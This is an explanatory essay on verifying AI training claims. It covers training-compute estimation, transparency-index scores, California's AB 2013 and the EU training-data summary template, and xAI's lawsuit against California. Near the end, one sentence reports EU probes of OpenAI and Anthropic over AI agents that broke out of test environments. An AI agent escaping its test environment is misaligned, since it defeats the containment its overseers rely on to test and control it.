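# Why AI companies and security agencies resist disclosure for verification, and how exposure can be limited

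## What verification asks AI developers to reveal

In AI governance, verification means checking that a developer or state is keeping a rule or agreement, using evidence beyond its own word. The verifier, the party that does the checking, can be a regulator, an outside evaluator, an international body or a rival state. Both companies and governments have reasons to want verification. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, observes that a company under a rule wants its rivals under the same rule, and that a country may refuse to restrain its own companies until it can see other countries restraining theirs.

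To check how a developer trained a model, a verifier usually has to learn something about the training data, the model or the machines used. Companies and security agencies would mostly prefer to keep this information secret.

A model's weights are the learned numbers that make it up, and anyone who copies them has the model. Its architecture is its design, meaning its layers, their sizes and how they connect. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). A declaration is what a developer or state reports about its own models, data or chips, and verification tests that report.

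A trade secret is information that is valuable because others do not generally know it, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The Coca-Cola recipe is the usual example, and the mix of data used to train a leading AI model might also qualify.

Classified information is information a government has formally marked as secret because its release could damage national security. Only people who have government clearance and need the information for their work may see it, so a company that holds some under a defence contract cannot decide on its own to show it to an inspector.

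### What a declaration leaves open

A law might plausibly prohibit AI models above a set amount of training compute without prior safety tests. The simplest way to administer it would be a form on which each developer lists its large training runs, the compute used for each and the dates of the tests. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* accepts self-reporting as a starting point, but not as a substitute for outside oversight.

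*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) is a working paper from the think tank RAND that had not yet gone through formal peer review. It divides the verifier's job into two tasks, checking that declared uses of large-scale compute comply with the rules and checking that there are no undeclared uses. It then divides each task further, because there is more than one way to cheat.

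A developer might lie about a run it has declared, for instance by reporting half the true compute. It might also truthfully declare a run that breaks the rule, such as a large run with no safety test, and hope that nobody notices. (Baker and colleagues give the example of a developer that honestly declares training data containing prohibited biological sequences.) It might declare one run at a known data centre and use the spare capacity there for an undeclared one. Or it might train the model somewhere the verifier doesn't know about. If a verifier can rule out all four, no large-scale use of compute has broken the rule, though in practice each check gives only a degree of confidence.

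A developer that means to cheat will do so in whichever way is least likely to be caught, so the overall chance of detection is roughly that of the weakest check. A regulator that demands a developer's entire training set but doesn't look for unreported data centres therefore exposes the developer a great deal and gains very little assurance.

Verification is also limited by scale. Baker and colleagues use "large-scale" to mean thousands of high-end AI chips running for several months. Smaller violations can fall within the measurement error, and a verifier would have to intrude on much smaller computing facilities to find them.

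A verifier can leave the developer's secrets alone and test only the products on sale, but such tests have limits. Baker and colleagues note that they miss models a developer uses internally or in secret, that a dishonest developer might recognise the tests and serve doctored answers, and that a model's behaviour does not reveal its training history, which determines whether it crosses a compute threshold. Visiting the site does not help much either. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, an inspector in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about what it is computing without special tools.

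### What a verifier would ask for

Nobody reads training compute off a dial. Baker and colleagues point out that it follows from a model's architecture and its training data, and for a standard language model the usual approximation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the compute in FLOP, N the number of weights in use for each piece of text, and D the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data. The 6 comes from counting about two operations per weight to run the model on a token and four more to adjust the weights afterwards. With invented but realistic figures, 500 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens give 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

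A verifier can also calculate the same quantity from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the fraction of that speed they achieve and the running time. Ten thousand chips with a top speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, working at 40 per cent of it for 90 days, perform about 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The two figures agree, which is some evidence for the declaration. If the hardware figure were twice as large, the verifier would want to know what else the chips were doing. A rival can also make such estimates, because any two of compute, model size and data size are enough to estimate the third.

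The Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which academic researchers score AI companies each year on what they publish, provides a longer list of what developers could be asked to reveal. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) uses 100 yes-or-no indicators, 34 of them about the resources that go into building a model. The table combines some of these indicators with the declarations that Baker and colleagues propose.

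| Kind of information | What a verifier might ask for | Why it matters under the example rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Number of tokens; main sources (crawled, licensed, taken from users, machine-generated); languages and subjects; overlap with the safety-test questions; access to samples or to the whole set | Gives D in the formula; shows whether the model had seen the test questions in training |
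| Architecture and methods | Number of weights and layer structure; training stages; training code and settings; any earlier model it derives from; dated copies of the weights from during training | Gives N in the formula; ties the finished model to the declared run; shows whether the tests came in time |
| Hardware | Type and number of chips; start and end dates; how hard the chips worked; energy use; owner and location; division of capacity between projects | Gives the independent estimate of C; shows whether there was room for an undeclared run |

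How much of this a verifier needs depends on wording that drafters can easily overlook. "Training compute" might mean only the final run, or it might include the experiments that led up to it. IBM told Wan and colleagues that its Granite 3 8B model cost about $10 million, of which $2 million went on the final pre-training run and the rest on processing data, searching for good settings, and later stages of training. Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, spent more on compute for the model than on research. A rule that counts only the final run lets developers keep their failed experiments, which rivals would want to see, from the verifier, but it also gives developers a reason to relabel part of the run as an experiment. "Prior" is also ambiguous. If a rule requires tests prior to release, the verifier needs a date and a finished model, but if it requires tests prior to crossing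 the threshold, the verifier needs a record made during the training run.

Verifiers also need not read everything they ask for. Baker and colleagues would have developers declare weights, training and usage data, and training code. As part of six largely independent layers of verification, they propose technology that takes in a great deal of information and reveals little more than a verdict. Much of that technology is still unbuilt or untested against serious attack, so verifiers today have fewer options than Baker and colleagues assume. When a company objects to a disclosure, it is still worth finding out whether it objects to publication, to an inspector reading the material, or to any use of it outside the company's control.

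### Copying, theft and lawsuits

People who object to disclosure often say they are worried about "sensitive information". That phrase covers at least three different fears, which call for different answers.

One concern is that rivals will copy what a developer discloses. A competitor that learns which data, architecture or training method worked can skip the expense of finding out for itself. The harm depends on whether the information reaches a competitor, so a regulator can prevent most of it by keeping the information confidential. The risk may remain if the regulator publishes what it learns or its staff later join rival firms.

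A hostile state could try to steal a model's weights from the developer or the verifier even if they are never published, and each additional copy creates another opportunity for theft. It could also use a list of data centres to choose military targets. Baker and colleagues regard declarations about how compute is used as highly sensitive, since these would contain weights and algorithms. They consider declarations about who owns which data centres less sensitive, and note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. The UN Scientific Advisory Board is more worried about such basic facts. It considers the conflict between transparency and security sharpest where location or computing capacity could reveal other strategic information. The nuclear precedent does not fully answer this concern, because it shows that two rivals accepted the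 exposure in return for an agreement they wanted, not that the exposure was harmless.

Companies may also overstate how much disclosure would harm security. Eight of the 13 companies that Wan and colleagues scored describe how they protect their model weights from theft. Anthropic and Google are among the eight, though both cite security as a reason not to disclose other indicators. Wan and colleagues judge that disclosure at this level does little or no harm to security.

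Developers also fear lawsuits and embarrassment. True but awkward information can harm a company even if no rival or spy gains anything from it. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright litigation discourages companies from describing their training data (Anthropic settled one such case, Bartz v. Anthropic, for $1.5 billion), and that publishing the results of risk tests could expose a developer to claims from people its model has harmed. A lawmaker may reasonably give this fear less weight than the others, or none, since the purpose of a disclosure rule is often to hold companies accountable. Developers therefore have an obvious incentive to present it as a worry about competition or security. That worry may also be real, because the same list of training sources can raise all of these concerns at once.

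### What developers publish now

In 2020 OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size and a breakdown of its training data. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) described the successor only as a Transformer-style model (the standard design for language models), trained on public and licensed data and then adjusted with human feedback. It gave no further details about the architecture, including the model's size, or about the hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models, but did not say which reason applied to which item. It did publish a graph showing that it had predicted GPT-4's performance from much smaller models, but the axis gave compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, without the absolute amount. OpenAI also said that it planned to give further technical details to third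 parties who could advise on weighing these concerns against the scientific value of openness.

The latest Transparency Index, published in December 2025, shows how common this reticence has become. Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies. Seven sent in reports, and the researchers compiled reports on six more from public sources. Two people scored every indicator independently, agreeing 89.4 per cent of the time, and each company could then contest its result. The average score was 40.69 out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. Scores were even lower for data, compute and the model itself, the areas a verifier of the example rule would care about most.

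| Company (model) | Data acquisition | Data properties | Compute | Model information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (o3) | 8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Anthropic (Claude 4) | 25% | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| Google (Gemini 2.5) | 33% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| Meta (Llama 4) | 33% | 20% | 22% | 75% |
| DeepSeek (R1) | 17% | 20% | 44% | 75% |
| IBM (Granite 3.3) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Average of all 13 | 31% | 15% | 26% | 38% |

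Companies disclose least about training data, on which California and the European Union have both passed disclosure laws. Only IBM names the sources it licenses data from, and no company reports how much its training data overlaps with the tests it uses. Only IBM and Writer disclose the compute used in their final training run. Wan and colleagues add that the developers of the models with the highest outside compute estimates disclose the least about compute, so a compute threshold would apply to the companies with the least public information.

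The drop in the average score from 58 to 40 probably exaggerates the decline in transparency. Only nine indicators carried over unchanged, and the researchers made several others stricter. The 2024 average also covered only companies that had volunteered reports, while the 2025 average includes newcomers such as xAI and Midjourney, which tied for last place with 14. The fall in participation is better evidence of a decline. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a results page from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, reports that 30 per cent of the companies contacted agreed to send reports, down from 74 per cent a year earlier. Some companies also disclosed less than before. AI21 Labs, one of the higher scorers, published its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

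Releasing a model's weights for anyone to download does not disclose its training data or training code. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none came with the account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), citing Stanford's annual survey of the field, reports that training code is rarely released either.

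IBM's score of 95 out of 100 is evidence against the claim that disclosure is impossible. Wan and colleagues conclude from the spread of scores that secrecy is largely a company's own choice. That seems right but incomplete. IBM sells mainly to businesses, which may value openness in a supplier, and rivals have less to gain from the details of a model that cost $10 million than from those of a frontier model. A company whose lead depends on its data and its spending on compute has more to lose by publishing the same facts, and how much more depends on the fact.

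## Working out what a training data disclosure gives away

Rivals and copyright holders mostly want to know different things about training data. A novelist wants to know whether a developer used her books. A rival probably assumes it did, and would rather know how much of the training data was fiction, what the developer filtered out and what it trained the model on afterwards. Disclosure rules in California and the European Union require developers to disclose more about where data came from than about how they used it, so the rules expose less than companies often claim, but also give a verifier little to check.

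### What each item reveals

The names of sources are most useful to people outside the AI industry. A newspaper that finds its website on a list can sue, ask the developer to pay for a licence, or block the developer's crawler (the program that collects web pages). A privacy regulator can look for forums where people have written about their health. A rival gains much less from a list of well-known websites. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), an opinion piece from a European think tank, argues that all the major developers use more or less the same public web data for pre-training (the first and largest stage of training), so their lists would be nearly identical. Nobody can test this until developers publish such lists, and the argument doesn't apply to a source that rivals have overlooked, such as an archive of repair manuals bought from a defunct publisher. Popular AI's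 *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) reports that xAI, which is challenging California's law in court, argues that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect.

A rival could use a list of licensing deals to see whom to approach and, if it gave prices, how much to offer. The rival might outbid the developer when a licence came up for renewal. Publishers without a deal could use the list to show that a market exists and to set their own price. Either way the developer would pay more, so it has commercial and legal reasons to keep the list private. A privacy regulator would care more about whether the people in the data had agreed to its sale than about the price.

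Rivals and verifiers can use the number of training tokens to estimate training compute, but the number is nearly useless to a copyright holder or a privacy regulator.

The mixture is the share of each kind of data, such as code or scientific papers. Developers look for good proportions by training smaller models and comparing them, and a rival that knew the mixture could skip many of those experiments. Copyright holders could also use it, since a publisher whose books made up a twentieth of the data could argue for a much larger payment than one whose books made up a millionth. Privacy regulators would seldom need the proportions, because people have rights over their personal data however small its share.

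Developers filter training data to remove material they may not lawfully use, such as pages whose owners have opted out or images of child abuse, and to remove text they consider too poor to learn from. Copyright holders and regulators need to know about the legal removals, while a rival would mainly want the quality filters, which take a lot of trial and error to develop. A drafter can ask about the legal removals without asking about the quality filters.

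Synthetic data is material that an AI model has generated. A rival would want to know which model produced it and with what instructions. The rival may also object if the developer trained on answers from the rival's own model, a method called distillation. Copyright holders also need to know which model generated the data, because a developer could otherwise train one model on copied books, train a second on the first model's output, and declare only that output.

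After pre-training, developers adjust a model using example answers, human ratings, practice tasks and sometimes users' conversations. Open Future's argument about shared web data covers only pre-training, so it gives no reason to think disclosing this later data would be harmless. A list of practice tasks would show a rival which skills the developer chose to train and how. Privacy regulators also have a strong interest in this stage, because users may not expect a company to train a model on their conversations.

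### What California and the EU require

California's AB 2013, a training data transparency law passed in 2024, has applied since 1 January 2026. Under section 3111 of the California Civil Code, anyone who offers Californians a generative AI system must post a "high-level summary" of the datasets behind it. The summary has to cover twelve items:

- the sources or owners of the datasets
- how the datasets serve the system's purpose
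- the number of data points, which may be a range
- the types of data points
- whether any of the data is under copyright, trademark or patent
- whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets
- whether they include personal information
- whether they include aggregate consumer information
- whether the developer cleaned or modified the data, and for what purpose
- when the data was collected
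- when the developer first used it
- whether the developer used synthetic data

Half of these items begin with "whether", and a developer can answer most of those with a yes or no. However, the law's definitions, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), count fine-tuning, validation and testing as training, as well as pre-training.

The law exempts systems whose sole purpose is either security and integrity or flying aircraft in national airspace, and systems developed for national security or defence that only a federal entity can use. A model sold to both the public and the military would not qualify for the national security exemption. Section 3111 contains no penalty. According to Popular AI, a legislative committee expected the state to enforce it through California's general Unfair Competition Law, and the state Justice Department has asked for money to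 do so.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content. They must use the form issued with the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (July 2025). Open-source developers must fill it in too.

| Item | California AB 2013 | EU template |
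|---|---|---|
| Sources | Sources or owners of datasets | Names of large public datasets; names of crawlers; the largest 10% of scraped domains |
| Licensing deals | Whether the developer bought or licensed data | Yes or no, plus the type of content (text, images and so on) |
| Size | Number of data points, in ranges if preferred | One of three ranges for each type of content |
| Mixture | Not listed | Not required |
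| Filtering | Whether the developer cleaned the data, and why | Steps taken to respect opt-outs and remove illegal content |
| Synthetic data | Whether the developer used it | Names of the marketed models that generated it; information about any others |
| Later stages | Fine-tuning, validation and test data included | All training stages; yes or no on user data; description of human-labelled data |

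The European Commission says it varied the level of detail required by source to protect trade secrets. Developers must reveal the most about public datasets, because anyone can already download them, and must name each one that exceeds 3 per cent of the public data of its type. They must reveal the least about licensed data, on the ground that the rights holders are parties to the licences. That reasoning holds for publishers but fails for an author whose publisher signed a deal without telling her. Developers have to name other private datasets, such as those from data brokers, only if the names are already public.

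The size ranges protect developers even more. For text, a developer ticks less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. If a model has 500 billion weights, the middle range corresponds to training compute of anywhere from 3 × 10²¹ to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is too wide to help a rival or a verifier much. The ranges also measure the size of the data, not the number of tokens processed, so a developer that trained on everything twice would tick the same box.

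The Commission asks for the most detail about web domains. A developer must list the top 10 per cent of the domains it scraped, ranked by how much content it took from each, so a company that scraped ten million domains would list a million. Small companies need list only the top 5 per cent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The list identifies websites but not pages or individual works, and a novelist's personal website would probably be too small to appear on it. For such cases, the Commission recommends but does not require that developers tell rights holders, on request, whether they scraped a particular domain.

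The synthetic data section could reveal to rivals that a company has an unreleased model, which the company would rather hide. Developers have to give information about their own unreleased models if they used them to generate training data.

While drafting the template, the Commission received more than 430 responses to a first consultation and later took account of comments from 111 stakeholders, including developers and business associations. Its notice does not record who asked for what. Planas Bou (2025) reports in *Europa abre la puerta a nuevas demandas contra los gigantes* that companies had until then mostly refused such disclosure by calling their data a trade secret. Open Future had proposed exact figures for the size and composition of datasets, and complains in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that the Commission settled for broad ranges. On quantities, at least, the outcome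 seems to favour the developers.

### What developers have published

The obligation took effect on 2 August 2025, but the EU could not enforce it for another year. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 with a single sentence about its training data. Google and Mistral disclosed little more about the models they released that autumn.

In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, researchers at Mozilla and the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, searched for public summaries of training content that used the EU template. They report in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) that they found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI, four from smaller developers, and a similar document from Microsoft. In March, they wrote in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026) that the leading developers,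 including OpenAI, Google and xAI, had still published none.

To grade the five documents, the researchers broke the template into 242 checks, such as whether a developer had given a contact address. They marked each check as met, partly met or not met and gave more weight to the important ones. They averaged the results into one grade for transparency (whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct) and another for usefulness (whether people can find and understand it). One researcher did the scoring and another verified it, which is weaker than two people scoring independently.

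The lab has since graded many more summaries, which it lists in *GPAI Training Transparency*. The table shows the original five grades and some later ones for the large developers.

| Model (developer) | Found by | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus (Swiss AI Initiative) | January 2026 | A | A+ |
| Bria 3.2 (Bria AI) | January 2026 | B+ | A |
| SmolLM3 (Hugging Face) | January 2026 | B+ | B+ |
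| Bielik v3 (SpeakLeash) | January 2026 | B+ | C+ |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | January 2026 | D | F |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | December 2026 | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | December 2026 | C+ | D+ |
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | December 2026 | C | C |
| Mistral Large 3 (Mistral) | December 2026 | C | C |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | December 2026 | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | December 2026 | C | D+ |
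| DeepSeek-V4 (DeepSeek) | December 2026 | D+ | D+ |

Microsoft's document was the only one of the first five to fail. In response to the template's question about publicly collected data, Microsoft wrote that it follows all relevant laws on personal information, and it left out the section on user data. But Microsoft had not labelled the document as an AI Act summary, so the company may not have meant it as one.

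These grades measure how well a summary serves its readers, not whether it complies with the law. Blankvoort and colleagues counted optional fields as mandatory, to reward developers who went further, so a company could fill in everything the Commission requires and still lose marks. A high grade doesn't always mean much exposure either. Bria, for example, trained only on licensed data, which the template barely covers.

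Enforcement prompted many more companies to publish. The lab had found 39 summaries within a week of 2 August 2026 and 80 by early December. By its preliminary analysis, another 46 models still needed one, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, several Gemini models and IBM's recent Granite models. IBM came top of the Transparency Index, so a missing summary is not always a sign of secrecy.

*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that none of the early summaries listed the websites the developer had crawled, although the template explicitly asks for them and copyright holders needed this information most. Anthropic wrote that "some data" was collected up to a certain date, and Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a method of filtering illegal content. Rights holders can't learn from either phrase what the company did for a particular model.

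On 29 August the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, sent its first formal requests for information. Some went to companies that had published no detailed summary and had not joined informal talks. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* counts more than 30 companies in that group, but this is probably the total number of requests. The Commission confirmed more than 30 requests on safety and copyright together, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026), and Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told TVN24 that about 20 companies had received questions about copyright and training data. A developer that breaks the summary rule risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission is now planning formal proceedings against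 OpenAI and Anthropic, but these concern AI agents that broke out of test environments, not data summaries, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*.

The statements under California's law are equally vague. A law firm's comparison on Mondaq finds that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic names a single dataset. Both list broad categories: public information, data from partners, data from users or human evaluators, and synthetic data. OpenAI states that its data "may be protected by copyright", which leaves unclear whether it includes any copyrighted material. Anthropic explains more, going through the law's twelve items in turn. It says it uses a general-purpose web crawler, whereas OpenAI does not specify how it collects public data. Anthropic also describes the personal information in its web data as incidental. Popular AI adds that OpenAI's statement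 covers its systems together and dates the start of collection to around 2018. It reports that xAI's statement also names only broad groups, such as public internet data and third-party material. A rival would learn almost nothing from these three statements, and a copyright holder little more.

### Whether competition or liability explains the secrecy

Companies usually defend this vagueness on competitive grounds. According to Mondaq, industry groups and developers worry that detailed public disclosure would let competitors reverse-engineer a training strategy or copy it using similar datasets. Critics reply that developers are more worried about being sued. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* notes that the threat of litigation is commonly cited as a reason for sharing less about training data. Blankvoort and colleagues think that developers became secretive both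 to gain an advantage over competitors and to avoid liability.

Companies' omissions are better evidence of their motives than their stated reasons. Many companies acknowledge using Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages released in dated versions, but most do not name the version. Knowing it would give a rival almost nothing, but a publisher could use it to check whether the archive contained her pages. The AI Accountability Lab also found that no summary mentioned any of the data sources currently disputed in lawsuits over AI training. Rivals can read about those sources in the court papers, so competition is a poor explanation for leaving them out.

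The missing lists of domains are harder to interpret. A copyright holder could use such a list in court, and a new company could use it to decide what to crawl, even if established developers learned little from one another's lists. Vague answers also take little effort to write, and a cautious legal department might prefer them even without a specific risk in mind.

Liability cannot fully explain the secrecy, though. When OpenAI stopped describing its models in 2023, it also withheld GPT-4's size and hardware, which are of no obvious use to a copyright holder. Companies also have a convincing competitive reason to keep data proportions, quality filters and later-stage data secret. But neither California nor the EU requires developers to publish proportions or the details of their quality filters, and both require only general information about later-stage data. The argument that disclosure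 helps competitors copy a company's methods is therefore fairly weak against these laws as they stand, though it would be much stronger against a law that required exact proportions. Lawmakers who hear this argument should ask which information the company is worried about disclosing.

Some critics of the present rules might be satisfied only by a more demanding law. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that a list of a dataset's contents reveals little about why the developer included them, and that these reasons determine whose material gets used and who bears the harm. For example, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all run their own crawlers, but outsiders don't know how those crawlers find new pages or prioritise them. Orr cites research suggesting that such choices can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites. He also argues that dataset documentation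 makes improvised decisions look like a tidy plan, which hides the fact that people could have contested them.

Orr is probably right that a summary cannot settle whether a dataset is fair. But the information he wants, including why a developer preferred one source to another and what it tried first, comes from the developer's experiments and is more valuable to a rival than anything in the current summaries. Publishing it would strengthen the argument that disclosure helps rivals copy a developer's work, which is now weak. Some of what Orr asks for may be better suited to confidential inspection than to publication.

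### What a summary can verify

Outsiders can check very little of what a developer declares in a public summary. The AI Office may check that the developer has filled in the form correctly, but it does not check whether the developer used a particular work. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes documentation about data from access to the data itself, which can mean asking whether a given document is in the dataset, seeing a sample, or seeing everything. The paper concludes that verifying documentation is extremely challenging for someone who has only the trained model.

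A model can memorise a text without repeating it, so its failure to recite a book does not prove that the book was left out of its training data. If it does recite a long passage from a book that its developer claims not to have used, the claim looks doubtful, although the passage may have come from a website that quoted it. Some facts about training data leave no trace in the model. Shen and colleagues point out that nobody can tell by questioning a model whether the people in its training data gave their consent.

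Confirming that a developer used the data it declared is easier than showing that it declared everything. Models tend to assign higher probability to text they were trained on, so a tester with samples of the declared data can compare their probability with that of similar text that was not in the training set. To find an omission, the tester has to guess what is missing and already have a copy of it. Even the easier test needs samples, which the public summaries don't provide.

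Outsiders can still catch some false statements. If a developer names its crawler and gives the months in which it collected data, a website owner can check both against her server records. A data supplier or a former employee may notice that a description is wrong, and a court can order an inspection of the data. All these checks require a statement specific enough to contradict. No one can disprove a statement that a company "may" have used something, so a drafter who wants verifiable summaries should require definite answers for each model.

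These summaries provide little evidence of whether a developer followed a rule requiring safety tests before a large training run. The size range is too wide to place a model above or below a compute threshold, and the EU template has no field for overlap between the training data and the safety tests. The developer does have to report the month in which it last acquired training data. If it claimed to have tested the finished model in March but reported acquiring data in June, a verifier would have good reason to question which model it had tested. The developer also doesn't have to publish a summary until it puts the model on the EU market, so a model that it keeps for its own use may never have one.

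## Judging a claim that disclosure destroys a trade secret

xAI, the Elon Musk company behind the Grok chatbot (now SpaceXAI), sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025 to stop him from enforcing AB 2013, three days before the law took effect. In X.AI v. Bonta, a federal judge had to test a claim companies make more often than they prove, that publishing facts about training data would destroy a trade secret.

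xAI's complaint describes training datasets and their uses as "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). xAI makes the argument most fully in its request to suspend the law while the case continues, *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). It claims trade secrets in the sources and sizes of its datasets and in its methods of cleaning them. It also objects to stating what types of data it uses and how the datasets serve the model. For most of the law's questions that begin with "whether", it objects only if California wants more than a yes or no.

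According to the motion, a rival might use each fact in a different way. A rival that learned xAI's sources would acquire the ones it was missing. If it knew how much data xAI had, it could look for gaps in its own collection, and it would learn from xAI's cleaning methods which data xAI thinks works best.

The day after it sued, xAI posted a short summary of its training data, which it says reveals no secrets. The company worries that California will call the summary inadequate. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), the judge let the case go ahead because the state would not rule out enforcement. The dispute is therefore mostly about how much more detail the state could demand.

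### Trade secrets as property

Under California and federal law, information is a trade secret if it has value because it is secret and its owner takes reasonable steps to protect it. xAI has good evidence that it takes such steps. Its employees sign confidentiality terms, it limits access to the people who need it for a project and to the time they need it, and it runs simulated security breaches. But a summary of carefully guarded datasets may still be worth nothing to a rival, so most disputes will be about whether secrecy gives the information value.

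The Takings Clause of the US Constitution bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. In Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984), the Supreme Court held that disclosing a trade secret could be a taking. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency test data on its pesticides in order to register them for sale, and Congress later allowed the agency to disclose much of that data. Whether disclosure was a taking depended largely on how the law protected the data when Monsanto submitted it. From 1972 to 1978 the statute guaranteed confidentiality for trade secrets, so Monsanto could reasonably rely on that guarantee. Monsanto had no claim for data submitted before 1972, when the law contained no such guarantee, or after 1978, when the company knew the agency might disclose the data and submitted it anyway in return for permission to sell.

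xAI relies on Monsanto for the principle that a trade secret consists mainly of the right to keep others out, so that the owner loses the property once others learn it. It argues that AB 2013 takes this right outright, which would entitle it to compensation without any weighing of interests. Failing that, it asks the court to weigh three things under Penn Central (1978), a case about development above a New York railway station: the economic harm, the owner's reasonable expectations when it invested, and the character of what the government did.

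On expectations, xAI says that it began work in early 2023, before legislators introduced the bill in January 2024, and that the law reaches back to models released since January 2022. It released Grok-1 in November 2023 and Grok-2 in August 2024, both before the governor signed the bill that September. Grok-3 and Grok-4 followed in 2025, when xAI already knew that it would have to publish a summary. Under the reasoning in the Monsanto case, the claim is therefore stronger for the data behind the older models. Even for those models, xAI can point only to general trade secret law, while Monsanto had a specific promise of confidentiality. xAI could answer that Monsanto needed a government registration to sell its pesticides, while nobody needs California's permission to offer a chatbot.

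### Compelled speech and vagueness

The First Amendment protects a speaker's right to stay silent, including about facts. The parties disagree about which of three tests a court should apply to a disclosure law, and the test determines how hard it is for the state to justify the law.

| Test | What the state must show | Who favours it |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | The law serves a compelling interest and fits it tightly | xAI |
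| Intermediate scrutiny (Central Hudson, 1980) | The law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary | The trial judge |
| Relaxed review (Zauderer, 1985, is the main example) | The statement is factual and uncontroversial, and the duty to make it is neither unjustified nor unduly burdensome | California and its supporters, on appeal |

The two lower tests apply to commercial speech, which includes advertising and, in some cases, product information for potential buyers. According to the legal publication Lawfare, the Supreme Court refused to apply Zauderer to a California law on abortion notices, a subject it considered controversial. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, applied strict scrutiny to a state law requiring social media companies to report on how they moderate content. xAI relies on both decisions. It also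 argues that AB 2013 favours some viewpoints over others, because the law exempts security, aviation and defence systems and a legislative analysis refers to finding biased data.

xAI's other speech argument is that the law would fail even the intermediate test. Consumers care how well a model performs, xAI says, and published test results would tell them more than a list of datasets, which only a competitor has the expertise to use.

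The vagueness claim rests on constitutional due process, which requires a law to give fair notice of what people must do. AB 2013 does not define "dataset" or "data point". xAI complains that it cannot tell whether a "high-level summary" means 100 words or 100 pages, or what else it might have to disclose, since the law's list of topics is not exhaustive. A vague law also makes a secrecy claim harder to judge. xAI has little to lose if "sources" means "public web pages", but it could lose a great deal if the word means every website and supplier.

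### Why the judge refused an injunction

On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal denied the injunction, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. He did not decide that AB 2013 was constitutional.

In the order, quoted in *Trade Secrets 2026* (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, 2026), Bernal accepted that datasets and details about them could "hypothetically" be trade secrets, but he found xAI's pleading too "generalized" and "abstract" for a ruling in its favour. The Ninth Circuit expects a company to describe its secret precisely enough to distinguish it from what the industry already knows. According to PPC Land, xAI admitted in its complaint that many AI companies' datasets overlap, but argued that the differences matter. It never alleged that its datasets were unique or meaningfully larger or smaller than its rivals', or that its cleaning methods were distinctive.

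The motion has the same weakness. To show that sources can be valuable, xAI describes developers who might take legal texts from less obvious websites or collect briefs on common legal questions, but it does not say that it has done either.

A company that has to identify a secret in order to protect it can do so without making it public, because courts routinely accept such details in sealed filings. xAI could also have made a more specific public claim without naming anything, for example that a tenth of its training data came from suppliers that no competitor used.

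Bernal found that AB 2013 probably regulates commercial speech, because the summaries help people choose between AI products. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), which quotes the order at length, includes his example of a customer who wants to know whether a developer trained its model on particular medical data. Bernal rejected the argument about viewpoints because the language about biased data came from a labour federation that supported the bill, not from a legislator or the law itself.

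Bernal was inclined to think that AB 2013 would satisfy Zauderer, but he applied the intermediate test because the Supreme Court has rarely used Zauderer outside cases about misleading advertising. He was not convinced that the summaries would be useless to every consumer. Still, he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win this claim if evidence showed that the summaries were of limited use to consumers or that California required more disclosure than it needed.

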